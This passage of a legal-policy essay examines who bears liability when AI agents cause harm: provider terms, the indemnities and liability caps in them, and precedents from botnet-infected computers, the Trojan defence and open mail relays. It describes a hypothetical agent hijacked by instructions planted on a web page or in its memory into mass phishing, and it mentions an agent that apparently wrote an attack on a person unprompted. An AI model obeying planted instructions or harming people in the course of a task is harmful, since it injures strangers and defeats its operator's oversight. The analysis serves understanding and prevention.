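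The model providers' terms are the most detailed. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in the American version effective 8 October 2025, define anything Claude does on a user's behalf as an "Action" and make the user responsible for "all Actions". Users also acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended". They may not use bots to access Claude unless they have an API key or Anthropic explicitly allows it.

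OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated 13 November 2026) make users responsible for what its personal agents (called Dots) and similar features do, share and buy. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions.

The framework's licence places almost no obligations on the operator. According to its *Credits* page, OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a standard free-software licence. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016) puts its length at 171 words. Anyone may use, change or sell the program if they keep the copyright and licence notice in copies. The program comes "as is", with no warranty, and its authors disclaim liability for claims arising from its use. The operator makes no promise about the agent's behaviour and has no account that anyone could suspend.

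Hosting companies mostly reserve the right to shut down what they run for users. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service*, updated on 11 November 2026, let the company stop running agents when a customer exceeds the usage limits. GitHub runs automated jobs for its users and may end those jobs or suspend the account if someone misuses them. Blocks, a marketplace for agents, makes users solely responsible for their instructions but warns that an agent may act differently each time it gets the same instructions.

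Platforms differ on whether they allow agents. GitHub requires a human to create every account. It allows "machine accounts" for automated tasks, but under the terms in force in 2026 a person must register the account, accept the terms for it, provide a valid email address and be "responsible for its actions". MJ Rathbun's operator was bound by that rule, if GitHub's terms were followed, but stayed anonymous because an email address needn't reveal a name.

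Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, changed its terms in March 2026, a few days after Meta bought it. Digital Today, citing a Business Insider report of 16 March, writes that users now bear full responsibility for their agents and that agents "are not granted legal rights", which a website has no power to grant.

Shops are stricter. eBay's user agreement, in the version that took effect for existing users on 20 February 2026, prohibits "buy-for-me agents" and other automated ordering without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Amazon's conditions of use have long excluded "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". That wording predates shopping agents and fits one that buys a single pair of shoes rather badly, though Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity leaves little doubt about what it wants. (Wikipedia instead approves bots one by one.)

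### Who pays whom

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, and a liability cap limits what one side can recover from the other. Both depend heavily on the operator's type of account.

Under Anthropic's American consumer terms, users must cover the company's losses and legal fees from any claim related to their use of Claude. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, require such an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, so a hobbyist with an ordinary ChatGPT account owes none.

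An operator who connects a model through an API key has a different contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover API keys and describe the service as "not for consumer use", but an individual can accept them, and many OpenClaw users need a key. The terms carried no date in November 2026, though ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an automated tracker's record, lists a version effective 17 June 2025. OpenAI's *Business Terms* cover its API, but they are undated and a newer services agreement may have replaced them.

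| Terms | Indemnity an individual owes | Most the provider pays the user | Grounds for suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US consumers, 8 October 2025 | Any claim related to their use | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Anthropic believes the user broke the terms; no notice needed |
| Anthropic, API keys, 17 June 2025 | Claims related to their inputs or to prohibited use | 12 months' fees | Anthropic reasonably believes there is a violation or a risk to the service; notice where it can |
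| OpenAI, US consumers, 1 January 2026 | None | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Breach, legal need, or possible harm to anyone; the user can appeal |
| OpenAI, API keys, undated | Claims related to their inputs, applications or prohibited use | 12 months' fees | Legal need, credible risk of harm, or repeated or material violations; notice where it can |
| MIT licence, no version date | None | Nothing | None |

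The liability caps in both API contracts do not apply to indemnities, and the caps in the consumer terms protect only the provider. There is therefore no cap on what a hobbyist owes under an indemnity.

### The April 2026 change

An operator can move from one of these contracts to another without meaning to. On 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The change took effect the next day. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude but had to pay for what they used, either as an extra on their account or through an API key.

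Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw because of cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) puts a day's work by one OpenClaw agent at $1,000 to $5,000 in API prices, while the Max subscription cost $200 a month. Some users reported that their bills would rise 10 to 50 times. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of trying to "lock out open source". He and an investor had negotiated with Anthropic and said they won a week's delay.

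The ban didn't last. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic planned to bring outside agents back under a separate monthly credit. Anthropic paused that plan on 15 June, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirmed that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits. An update on 7 October added API credits to some plans but did not change that arrangement.

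OpenClaw's *Anthropic* page offers two routes to Claude, an API key or an existing Claude Code login. A hobbyist who uses the login is relying on a second-hand report of what unnamed Anthropic employees said. KOCPC, a technology blog, quotes OpenClaw's documentation as saying that Anthropic staff told the project this use of logins "is allowed again". But the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page still forbids outside developers from routing requests through subscribers' credentials on their users' behalf, and Anthropic may enforce this without notice.

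Anyone who bought an API key in April to keep an agent running also accepted a contract meant for businesses. Anthropic made the change to save computing capacity, but for those users it also changed who would pay after an accident.

### What the terms cannot do

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Dana's twelve victims never accepted Anthropic's terms or OpenClaw's licence, so neither the caps nor the disclaimers reduce what they could claim from those companies or programmers. (The rule against recovering purely financial losses may still defeat the claim.)

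People harmed by Dana's agent can't enforce her promises either, because her agreement to be "responsible" for it is with the provider. Contract law allows an agreement to benefit outsiders, and Anthropic and OpenAI both use this to cover their own suppliers, licensors and affiliates. Neither company's terms cover people harmed by a user's agent, though one sentence could add them.

Consumer law can also strike out a one-sided clause. Under the European Union's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term the consumer had no chance to negotiate is not binding if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar rule. The Next Web reported that in Australia, where the gym case happened, Delaney told the ABC that existing law could apply to a business that supplied a defective service.

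American users have less protection. Courts there can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" term, but it is hard to predict when they will. California law, which governs both companies' American terms, has a firmer rule. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents anyone from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, dated 28 September 2025 and updated on 8 October, contains no general indemnity, though customers who materially break the terms may have to cover Anthropic's losses. Anthropic accepts liability for death or injury caused by its negligence and confirms the customer's legal right to a service of satisfactory quality. A hobbyist in Munich who uses an API key might lose these protections under the contract's wording, but European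 courts decide who is a consumer by what the person was doing, regardless of how the contract labels them.

Breaking a website's terms of service is not automatically a crime. The Ninth Circuit held in *Power Ventures* that doing so does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### Terms as evidence

An outsider who can't enforce the terms may still be able to use them in court. In its section on agents, OpenAI tells users to set limits and review what the agent does, which can help a victim show that the danger was foreseeable and a precaution was available. An operator who accepted those terms and then let an agent send email unchecked for a month would have difficulty arguing that nobody could have foreseen the need to check it.

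Ticking a box to accept terms of service proves only that a user had the chance to read a warning. That may be enough to show negligence but not, in England, recklessness. Companies also write terms to protect themselves. If a provider told users to check every output, a court would probably not treat a user as careless for skipping one.

OpenAI's wording dates from November 2026, so it can't show what an operator knew in April. Anthropic's consumer terms already included a warning about unintended Actions more than six months before Bird's agent cancelled a stranger's place.

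The same warnings can be used against the company that wrote them, because a provider that tells every customer its agent may not act as intended can hardly claim in court that it never foresaw this.

### Dana's accounts

Dana will probably lose some accounts before anyone asks her for money. Her email provider has the clearest reason to act, because 20,000 phishing messages left her address overnight. Her model provider may act too. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to deceive people or to get into systems without authorisation, and it holds users responsible for all activity under their accounts, so it could suspend her even though she was asleep. OpenAI could suspend her without finding a breach, because a risk of harm to anyone is enough. Nobody can withdraw her copy of OpenClaw, and she could connect it to another company's model within minutes.

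Suspension is the quickest help the terms offer to outsiders. It might save a thirteenth victim, but it pays nothing to the first twelve.

The model provider could claim money from Dana if someone first made a claim against it. Suppose she used an Anthropic API key, the twelve sued Anthropic, and a court made it pay 10% of their $60,000. If Anthropic also spent $40,000 on lawyers, the indemnity could require Dana to pay $46,000. With an ordinary OpenAI consumer account, she would owe no indemnity for the same incident.

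She would have decent arguments against paying. The indemnity for API users covers claims related to their "Inputs", meaning what they submit to the model. Her framework submitted the web page containing the planted instructions, but a stranger wrote them, and she could argue that she never really provided them. The indemnity also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own "violations of law", which might include negligence. In any case, California courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the indemnified party's own active negligence. A provider also has little to gain from pursuing a hobbyist with $5,000 in savings.

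Dana's own claim against the provider is worth very little. Suppose she has paid the victims $12,000 and blames a model that was unusually easy to hijack. If she has a $20-a-month consumer subscription, the provider's liability to her is capped at $120 with Anthropic and $240 with OpenAI. Anthropic's American terms also disclaim direct losses, so she might not get even the $120. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence claims as well as contract claims, which would probably prevent her from making the company contribute its full share of the damages. OpenAI's cap applies to its liability "under these Terms" and doesn't mention negligence, so she would have a stronger argument that it doesn't limit such a claim. No such cap applies to the twelve victims, so their claims are far more dangerous to the provider than a claim from its own customer.

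In Europe she could argue that the model was not of satisfactory quality. But no model resists every prompt injection, so she would have to show that hers was worse than a customer could reasonably expect. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't limit its liability by contract. The directive would help her if the agent had destroyed her family photographs, but it doesn't cover money she had to pay to other people.

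### Should users carry all the risk?

Companies have a fair case for putting the risk on users. A model provider sees the requests that reach its servers, but it can't see whether the operator left a control panel open, which passwords are on the computer or what else the agent can reach. GitHub sees only an account. The operator knows or can find out these things, and decides most of them.

Covering the losses that agents cause would also force providers to raise their prices. In the earlier example, a careful operator's agent still had a 1% annual chance of causing a $50,000 loss, or $500 a year on average. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, so the provider would have to charge roughly three times as much. People who use agents only to summarise the news would then be paying for losses caused by agents with command-line access.

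The case against is that users have no say in these contracts and no good way to judge what they are accepting. Birhane (2026) examines the terms of six generative AI services from the position of an EU consumer, raises concerns about how they treat responsibility and liability, and notes that people generally don't understand terms of use well. Reading the terms more carefully would help only to a limited extent, because a hobbyist can't test how often a model obeys planted instructions, can't retrain it, and may not notice when the provider replaces it with a new version. The provider can do all of this, and it can spread a loss over millions of customers.

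These arguments concern different risks, and the terms would be fairer if they treated those risks differently. It is reasonable to hold operators responsible for the permissions they grant and the supervision they promise, but much less reasonable to make them cover a provider's losses from weaknesses in its own model, as Anthropic's American consumer indemnity could do. That clause is evidently not essential to the business, since OpenAI sells individuals agents that can spend their money without asking for an indemnity, and Anthropic's European consumer terms have no general one.

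## How owners of botnet-infected computers are treated

For more than 25 years, criminals have attacked strangers through private individuals' computers, usually with a botnet, which is a set of infected computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. These owners are the closest precedent for Dana, since in both cases an outsider gave the orders and the owner's machine carried them out. Courts and police have mostly treated the owners of infected computers as victims, for reasons that only partly apply to her.

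### What an infected computer does to other people

Malware can infect a computer when its owner opens a malicious attachment, or when an attacker's program finds an unpatched flaw or a weak password. The malware then connects to a channel that the attacker controls and receives the attacker's commands through it. *Liability for Botnet Attacks* (Chandler, 2006) lists the main uses of infected computers: sending spam and phishing emails, stealing passwords, faking clicks on adverts and launching denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines send a website so many requests that nobody else can use it. Criminals could rent infected computers for 5 to 10 cents each.

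Botnets have since spread to routers and web cameras. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the online infrastructure behind four botnets that had taken over more than three million such devices, according to Krebs on Security. A criminal can also pass traffic through a stranger's router so that the traffic seems to come from an ordinary home. The Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service* describes SocksEscort, a network that used thousands of home routers in large-scale fraud.

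The owner often doesn't notice the infection. Chandler explains that people who write botnet malware try not to disrupt the infected computer, because an owner who noticed a problem might remove the malware.

### Why victims don't sue the owners

No court appears to have held a home user liable for an attack that someone else launched from their infected machine. The closest case is a lawsuit that C.I. Host, a Texas web-hosting company, brought after a denial-of-service attack in February 2001. The company alleged that the defendants had carried out the attack or allowed someone else to do so, and they replied that they were also victims of a hacker. TaoSecurity's *Holding Owners of Compromised Computers Responsible* (2003) says that C.I. Host's lawyers persuaded a judge to issue an order, but the case never went to trial.

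Many people expected more lawsuits. *Suing the Insecure* (Henderson and Yarbrough, 2002) called it "a virtual certainty" that negligence claims would soon become common unless legislation restricted them. *More Is Different* (Heverly, 2020) still treated the owner's duty of care as an open question.

According to Chandler, a businessman paid $1,000 in 2003 for attacks that cost the victims over $2 million. If 20,000 computers had contributed equally, each owner's share would have been about $100. No victim would spend money tracing an owner, possibly in another country, to recover that amount. Under joint and several liability, the victim could instead claim the whole $2 million from one owner, which Heverly considers plainly unfair to someone with one or two computers.

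It is also hard to prove that any one owner caused the harm, because an attack by 20,000 computers would probably have succeeded with 19,999. Courts sometimes avoid this problem by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but contributing one home computer out of 20,000 is unlikely to qualify.

There is also no agreed standard of care. Henderson and Yarbrough suggest that a home user might have to install software updates and a firewall (a program that blocks unwanted connections), which cost about $40 at the time. Heverly points out that updates sometimes break other programs, so it can be sensible to wait and see whether other people have problems. The two views could disagree about whether someone who waits a fortnight to update is careless or prudent.

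The rule against recovering purely economic loss may be another obstacle, though these scholars disagree about how serious it is. Chandler thinks the owner of a website that goes offline has probably suffered only economic loss. Heverly expects American courts to treat the disruption of the site's servers as physical harm, by analogy with a case in which eBay complained about another company's automated searches of its site. Dana's twelve phishing victims couldn't use that argument, because nothing happened to their computers.

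Another explanation, from Henderson and Yarbrough, is that victims worry about becoming defendants themselves. A company that wins damages from the owner of an insecure computer helps create a rule that the next victim can use against it.

### The case for making owners pay

Henderson and Yarbrough argue that people who leave their computers insecure can be negligent when an attacker uses those computers to harm others. In February 2000 a 15-year-old in Montreal, known as Mafiaboy, used other people's computers to bring down websites including CNN, Yahoo! and Amazon. He could never have paid for the damage, but some of the computers he preferred belonged to universities, which had money and weak security. The danger was well known, and Henderson and Yarbrough see no reason to excuse carelessness online that courts would punish on the road. They compare it to driving a car that has been recalled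 for losing control, which is negligent. They would expect much less of a family with one computer than of a university with hundreds.

Chandler also argues that owners spend too little on security because they bear little of the harm when their computers attack someone else, and much of what they spend protects other people. Liability would correct this in principle, but Chandler doubts that suing or fining owners is practical, since it would be expensive and many of them live abroad. Even careful owners' computers can be infected before an update is available. Chandler would therefore consider making internet providers liable, because they can limit outgoing email and disconnect infected customers, but concedes that this could raise prices and encourage providers to spy on their customers.

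Heverly rejects the comparison with a faulty car. A driver uses the car while it is dangerous, whereas an infected computer works normally for its owner and harms nobody until the attacker sends an order. Heverly compares the attacker to someone hiding under a parked car and using it to throw rocks at people far away. The owner's carelessness let the attacker in, but the owner does not control the attack.

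Heverly proposes dividing owners mainly by how much computing and network power they contributed to the attack, and to a lesser extent by their expertise and why they were online. Large companies would have a duty of care, but most home users would not, because they contribute so little and the threat of ruinous lawsuits might drive them off the internet. Liability can depend on the target. A small business with 15 infected computers would contribute almost nothing to an attack on Google, but it might do serious damage to another small business and could then be liable.

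This protects the owner of an infected laptop much better than it protects Dana. Her agent sent all 20,000 phishing emails, so its contribution to the $60,000 loss was 100%. She is a private person with no commercial purpose, which counts in her favour, but Heverly gives that less weight than the contribution. The practical obstacles to suing her are also smaller, because twelve people who can sue one defendant for $60,000 have a much better reason to do so than a company that would have to sue 20,000 defendants for $100 each.

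*A Proposed Civil Liability Framework for Disrupting Botnets* (Nash, 2020) bases liability more narrowly, on failure to patch. The manufacturer of a smart device would be liable if it didn't develop a patch for a known flaw, and the user would be liable if they didn't apply an available one. Under this rule, an operator who ignored a critical OpenClaw update for two months would be liable, but one whose agent obeyed a planted instruction would not, since no patch for prompt injection exists.

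### The Trojan defence

In criminal cases, owners have argued that someone else was using their computer. Lawyers call this the Trojan defence, after the Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as or hidden in something that looks harmless. The defence succeeded in three cases in England in 2003, on very different evidence.

In April, prosecutors dropped a case against Karl Schofield over 14 indecent images of children. A defence expert had found a Trojan on his computer, and prosecutors accepted that the Trojan had probably downloaded the images, Pinsent Masons reported. In July, Julian Green was cleared of similar charges after examiners found several Trojans on his computer. Help Net Security's *Teen Hacker Cleared By Jury*, which mentions Green's case without naming him, contrasts it with that of Aaron Caffrey, who was acquitted that October although nobody had found a Trojan.

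Caffrey, who was 19, stood trial for a denial-of-service attack that disrupted the Port of Houston's computers in September 2001. Prosecutors alleged that his intended target was a woman who had made anti-American remarks in a chatroom. Both sides agreed that the attack came from his computer. The computer also held an attack program labelled "coded by Aaron", according to Packet Storm, and the addresses of more than 11,000 vulnerable servers, according to HITB's *Teen rides Trojan Horse defense* (2003). Caffrey admitted belonging to a group called Allied Haxor Elite, but said that other hackers had used a Trojan to launch the attack and plant the evidence.

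Examiners found no trace of this Trojan. According to SCL's *Driving a Trojan Horse and Cart through the Computer Misuse Act* (2004), Caffrey said it had deleted itself, and the prosecution replied that no such technology existed. The jury acquitted him after a few hours. The prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so the jury could acquit Caffrey without believing his story, as long as it thought the story might be true.

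Some security experts thought the verdict would encourage false claims. Richard Starnes of Cable & Wireless warned, in a report reposted by Information Security News, that criminals might infect their own computers in advance so they could blame the malware if police caught them.

An agent's log could settle this kind of dispute more often. A prompt injection works only if it is in the model's input, so a complete log would show the web page containing the planted instruction, followed by what the agent did next. The model provider may also have kept a copy of the request, which neither the hijacker nor the operator could delete. If Dana claimed that the instruction had erased itself, an investigator could ask the provider for that copy.

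Other hijackings are harder to recognise. Orders a stranger types into an exposed control panel look like Dana's own unless the log records which internet address they came from. An instruction saved in the agent's memory may take effect days later, so a log that covers only the last day would make the agent seem to have acted alone. If OpenClaw's default settings have let the computer clear the log at a restart, Dana has little more evidence than Caffrey had.

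A dishonest operator could imitate Starnes's scenario by planting instructions on a web page and sending the agent to read it. Investigators would want to know who created the page and when, and whether the operator had told the agent to go there. They could also give the same page to the same model and see how often it followed the instructions.

A log that clears Dana of a crime by showing that a stranger gave the orders may help the twelve sue her, because it would also show that she had set no limit on outgoing email. Owners use the Trojan defence to deny that they carried out an attack. Negligence law covers whether they should have prevented it, which the English juries and prosecutors of 2003 had no reason to consider.

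### Cleaning up instead of suing

Internet providers and governments have focused mostly on getting infected machines cleaned. The simplest method is for the provider to notify the customer, but customers routinely ignore these notices. Some providers therefore use quarantine, also called a "walled garden", which blocks normal internet access and redirects the customer to a page that explains the infection and how to remove it.

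Çetin, Altena and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied 1,208 home customers whom a medium-sized internet provider had quarantined 1,736 times between April and October 2017. Customers could easily release themselves the first two times, and about two-thirds did. Even so, 71% of those who released themselves had removed the malware during their first quarantine. Most people evidently clean up once they know about the problem and can't overlook it.

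Some of the same researchers reported another test in 2019, with 220 customers whose routers, cameras or similar devices were infected with Mirai malware. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined devices were clean. Customers who received only an email did no better than those who received nothing. But between 58% and 74% of devices recovered without any notice, so quarantine explains only part of the 92%.

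Japan looks for vulnerable devices before anyone has infected them. Under a project called NOTICE, a government research institute, NICT, scans the country's internet addresses and tests whether devices accept weak passwords. Internet providers then warn the owners. Trying passwords on other people's devices is normally illegal, so Japan changed the law to give NICT the task for five years from 1 November 2018. Scanning began the following February. The highest monthly count of vulnerable devices in those five years was 10,000 or more, according to a NICT paper, *パスワード設定不備の IoT 機器における悪用リスクの実態解明*.

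The project is still running. A second phase began in April 2024 and brought in device manufacturers, and by 2026, 96 internet providers and 10 manufacturers were taking part (Takashima, 2026, *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか*). The project now also looks for flawed firmware (the software built into a device) and existing infections. On the worst day of April 2025, it detected 1,011 devices that Mirai had probably infected, though the count may include some devices twice (衛藤, 2025, *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況*).

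American police have gone further and changed the devices themselves. With a court's permission, the FBI remotely deleted malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers that Chinese hackers had taken over. Most were Cisco and NetGear models that the manufacturers no longer updated, according to SecurityWeek, so the owners had no patch to install. A Justice Department statement describes a similar operation in January 2024 against a botnet run by Russian military intelligence.

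The FBI did this again on a larger scale in 2026. Operation Masquerade, which the Justice Department announced on 7 April, removed Russian military hackers from thousands of private routers. The hackers had been redirecting internet traffic to steal passwords. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reports that the owners didn't know about the operation beforehand. Each operation had its own court order, so owners can't count on the FBI to clean their devices. When the authorities disrupted Sality, a botnet that had existed since 2003, the Justice Department called the infected machines "victim computers" and said their owners were typically unaware of what had happened.

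Some of these methods would work on agents. A scan like Japan's could find control panels that operators have left open to the internet, since O'Reilly found hundreds with a quick search. It couldn't find an agent that is likely to follow a planted instruction, because that agent works normally until it reads one. An internet provider could quarantine Dana's home connection after a flood of phishing emails, but if the agent sends them through a webmail account, the email provider is much more likely to notice.

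### How far Dana resembles an infected owner

Dana's lawyer would like a court to see her as another victim. The owner of an infected computer didn't install the malware, gained nothing from it, couldn't see it working and was an amateur facing a professional. Dana can say some of the same things about the planted instructions.

Dana didn't write or ask for the instructions that hijacked her AI agent. But a botnet attacker has to get a new program onto the owner's computer, whereas Dana had already installed one that could send email, run commands and act on written instructions. Her hijacker only had to supply the instructions. Dana had also chosen the permissions that determined how much damage those instructions could do.

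The difference in benefit between Dana and the owners of infected routers is smaller than it first appears, because she gained nothing from the phishing and they get plenty of use out of their routers. However, Dana wanted an agent that would act overnight without asking her, and that feature let the emails go out. Router owners did not choose their routers for the weak factory passwords. It is fairer to ask people to pay for a risk when they have chosen the feature that creates it.

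Dana also had a better chance of finding out than the owner of an infected computer. Botnet malware hides, and Chandler notes that some of it shuts down antivirus software, but Dana's agent may have left a log and a folder with 20,000 sent messages. She could not have checked either while she was asleep, though an alert could have woken her.

The agent operator's strongest point is that she was an amateur. Skilled attackers can still hijack some of the best models, and she can't retrain a model any more than a router's owner can rewrite its firmware. That is a good reason not to blame her for the model's mistake, but it does little to excuse leaving the control panel open, since a stranger can use it without any skill.

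The developers who received OpenClaw through the malicious Cline update are in the same position as owners of infected computers, because they never chose to run it. If Dana kept her software current and a web page still fooled her agent, she deserves similar treatment for the hijacking, but not for letting the agent send unlimited email. If she left her control panel open or ignored a critical update for months, she does not deserve that treatment. An equally careless router owner would probably escape liability in practice, but largely because their share of the damage was tiny and hard to trace, unlike Dana's.

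The comparison with owners of infected computers does not help Bird, because no outsider took over his agent. It does not help MJ Rathbun's operator either, if the agent wrote its attack on Shambaugh unprompted.

A warning also makes the infected owner more responsible. A customer who has seen the quarantine page can no longer say the infection was invisible, and one who clicks "release" without removing the malware has chosen to leave other people at risk. Dana would make the same choice if she found the 20,000 emails in the morning and let the agent run again that night with the same settings.

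## Open mail relays and unsecured Wi-Fi

Strangers can use some equipment without breaking in, because of how its owner set it up, whereas an attacker has to break into a computer to add it to a botnet. An open relay is a mail server that forwards email from any sender, including spammers, to any recipient. A Wi-Fi network without a password lets anyone within range use the household's internet connection. If Dana left her agent's control panel open to the internet without a password, she made the same kind of mistake.

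Running an open relay was once considered good manners, but within about five years it came to be considered a fault, mainly because other administrators stopped accepting mail from people who did it. Courts had little to do with the change. They have ruled on open Wi-Fi several times, but in copyright cases.

### From courtesy to fault

Before a machine sends an email, it gives the receiving server the recipient's address. An ordinary server accepts the message only if the recipient has an account there or the sender is authorised to use the server. An open relay accepts any message and forwards it.

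Open relays were once helpful because a machine that couldn't deliver a message could hand it to another with better routing information. In guidance published in 2000, RIPE, a forum of European network operators, said relaying had made email "extremely robust". A Canadian spam fighter known as Der Mouse recalled in Salon's *A spam cop goes AWOL* (2001) that people once got "funny looks" for running a mail server that wasn't an open relay.

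Around 1997, administrators blocked the servers of an advertising company, Cyber Promotions, and it began relaying its spam through other companies' servers instead, according to Spamhaus' *The return of the open relays* (2013). A spammer could send one message with a long list of recipients and leave the relay to make the copies. The spam appeared to come from the relay, and anyone who blocked the relay also lost its owner's legitimate mail. The owners often couldn't send or receive their own email during an attack, and spent hours cleaning up afterwards.

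By 1999, better connections had removed the need for relaying, and RIPE's guidance calls relaying for unauthorised people "quite improper". Someone who ran an open relay that year was doing what a considerate owner had done ten years earlier, but in terms of Hand's formula, the burden of closing the relay had fallen and the expected harm from leaving it open had risen. Closing it still imposed some burden, because employees working from home or travelling could no longer send mail through their company's server as easily.

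### Standards, defaults and blocklists

Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (RFC 2505), called unauthorised relaying theft of the relay's resources. The document is an official recommendation of the internet's main standards body, written mainly for software makers. It required mail programs to be able to refuse unauthorised relaying and to keep logs that would let someone trace an incident later, and it recommended that they be able to limit the flow of mail. Lindberg left it to others to tell administrators how to set these controls. A later recommendation, RFC 5068 (2007), addressed the people who run the servers and required them to check the identity of anyone submitting outgoing mail. This also solved the travellers' problem, because an employee who logs in can send mail from anywhere.

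RIPE's guidance applied to individuals through their internet providers. A provider had to forbid its customers from running open relays, and had to disconnect any it found until the customer fixed them. A model contract clause also let the provider scan customers' machines for relays.

Software makers helped by changing default settings. Sendmail, a widely used mail program, stopped relaying mail for strangers by default in May 1998, according to its *8.9.0 Release Notes* (1998). An administrator who still wanted an open relay had to turn on a feature called "promiscuous_relay".

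A new default does nothing for people who keep the old version, but blocklists gave them a reason to upgrade. A blocklist is a published list of internet addresses, and administrators can set their servers to reject mail from any address on it. The engineer Paul Vixie started the best-known one, run by the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). According to Salon, MAPS listed a server only after spam had come from it and its administrator had failed to fix the problem. Alan Brown, who ran a rival list called ORBS from New Zealand, tested servers all over the internet and listed open relays immediately, even if no spammer had used them. Owners found out they were listed when their mail started bouncing, then upgraded their software and asked to be removed.

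### What closed the relays

The best measurements of open relays come from *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002). Hoffman, who worked for an industry association, tested 500 mail servers on each of five occasions by trying to send a message through them.

| Survey | Open relays | Average fall per six months since the last survey | New since the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% | | |
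| July 1998 | 36.4% | 30% | Sendmail's new default |
| July 1999 | 17.6% | 30% | RFC 2505 |
| January 2001 | 6.4% | 29% | RIPE's guidance |
| August 2002 | 0.4% | 58% | |

The fall was remarkably steady for the first three years, with no visible jump after Sendmail changed its default or Lindberg published the standard. The first drop came too soon for either to explain much of it, since Sendmail's new version was only two months old in July 1998. Blocklists were already operating, so they are a likelier cause, along with administrators' own experience of abuse. After that, the causes are hard to separate, because a blocklist gave the owner a reason to upgrade and the new default made the upgrade close the relay. (The last figure in the third column is unreliable, because only two of the 500 servers were still open.)

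Hoffman drew the servers from the association's mailing lists, whose members probably ran their servers better than most people did. Spamhaus reports that the total number of active relays grew through 2001, levelled off between 200,000 and 250,000 in 2002 and then declined. Both accounts can be true if the number of servers on the internet was growing quickly.

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) campaigns against open relays came too late to explain the fall that Hoffman had already measured by 2002. In May 2003, the FTC announced that it and its partners had identified 1,000 potential open relays, at most 0.5% of Spamhaus's total for the year before. Fourteen agencies signed a letter urging the owners to close them. Techdirt's *Feds Going After Open Relays* (2003) noted that running a relay wasn't illegal, so the agencies could only try to educate people. In a second campaign, the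 FTC (2004) and 36 other agencies wrote to the owners of tens of thousands of potentially open relays and similar servers. The letters may have closed some of the remaining relays.

Closing relays did not reduce the total amount of spam. In *Spam project pulls plug*, Broersma (2006) reports that the share of spam sent through open relays fell from about 90% to under 1% in five years, while spammers moved to botnets. Lindberg had warned that spammers would find the last 1% of open relays or connect to recipients' servers directly. There might have been even more spam if the relays had stayed open, so Hoffman went too far in concluding that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of relays. Still, an administrator who closed a relay mostly protected the server and its reputation, and did much less for the people who received spam.

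### Exclusion by peers

Blocklists punished people without the protections a court would provide. MIT's network manager complained in a 1999 Harvard class that ORBS kept blocking the university because of a few computers on a large campus. According to the Berkman Center's notes from the class, *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, MIT got off the list fairly quickly because it was MIT, and some companies made an exception for it. Small businesses lacked that influence. Vixie admitted in the same class that blocking sometimes stopped mothers from emailing their children at college, but he considered it a necessary evil.

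Brown used ORBS against people who weren't running relays. Salon reports that he listed servers whose owners blocked his tests, and the website of an anti-spam group that had quarrelled with him. In May 2001 the New Zealand High Court ordered him to remove an internet provider's servers, and ORBS went offline about a week later. Many administrators also objected to the tests. One said that ORBS had repeatedly tested his servers for 45 minutes at a time, although he had no open relay. When a later project tested another critic's server with three emails, Glass (2002) replied in *more on Champ.Mitchell* that the burden was trivial and the tests did good.

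A blocklist can also do harm after its operators lose interest. The volunteers behind the Open Relay Database (ORDB) closed it in December 2006. Fifteen months later, it began listing every address on the internet as an open relay (Siles, 2008, *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*). Servers that still consulted it rejected all their incoming mail.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig called the people behind blocklists "vigilantes" and argued that internet policy shouldn't be made this way. Another law professor, Post (2000), wrote in *What Larry Doesn't Get* that "activists" described them just as well and that decentralised decisions were a perfectly reasonable way to make policy. At the Harvard class, Post added that nobody had to use a list and that shunning people was milder than a law under which the government could seize their property or jail them. MIT's manager answered that internet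 providers chose the lists and imposed them on their customers. Post said customers could change provider, but this works only if they know which list their provider uses and have another provider to switch to. Most of the law students who voted at the end thought private boycott lists weren't accountable enough.

American courts gave little help to people on the blocklists. In *Pallorium, Inc. v. Jared* (O'Leary, 2007), an investigation agency sued the operator of a free blocklist for negligence, saying he had mistakenly listed it as an open relay. At one point, servers checked between 12% and 20% of all email against his lists. A California appeals court held that section 230 protected him, because it covers people who give others the technical means to block material they find objectionable, even if the filter blocks too much. The opinion is unpublished, so lawyers generally can't cite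 it as precedent in California.

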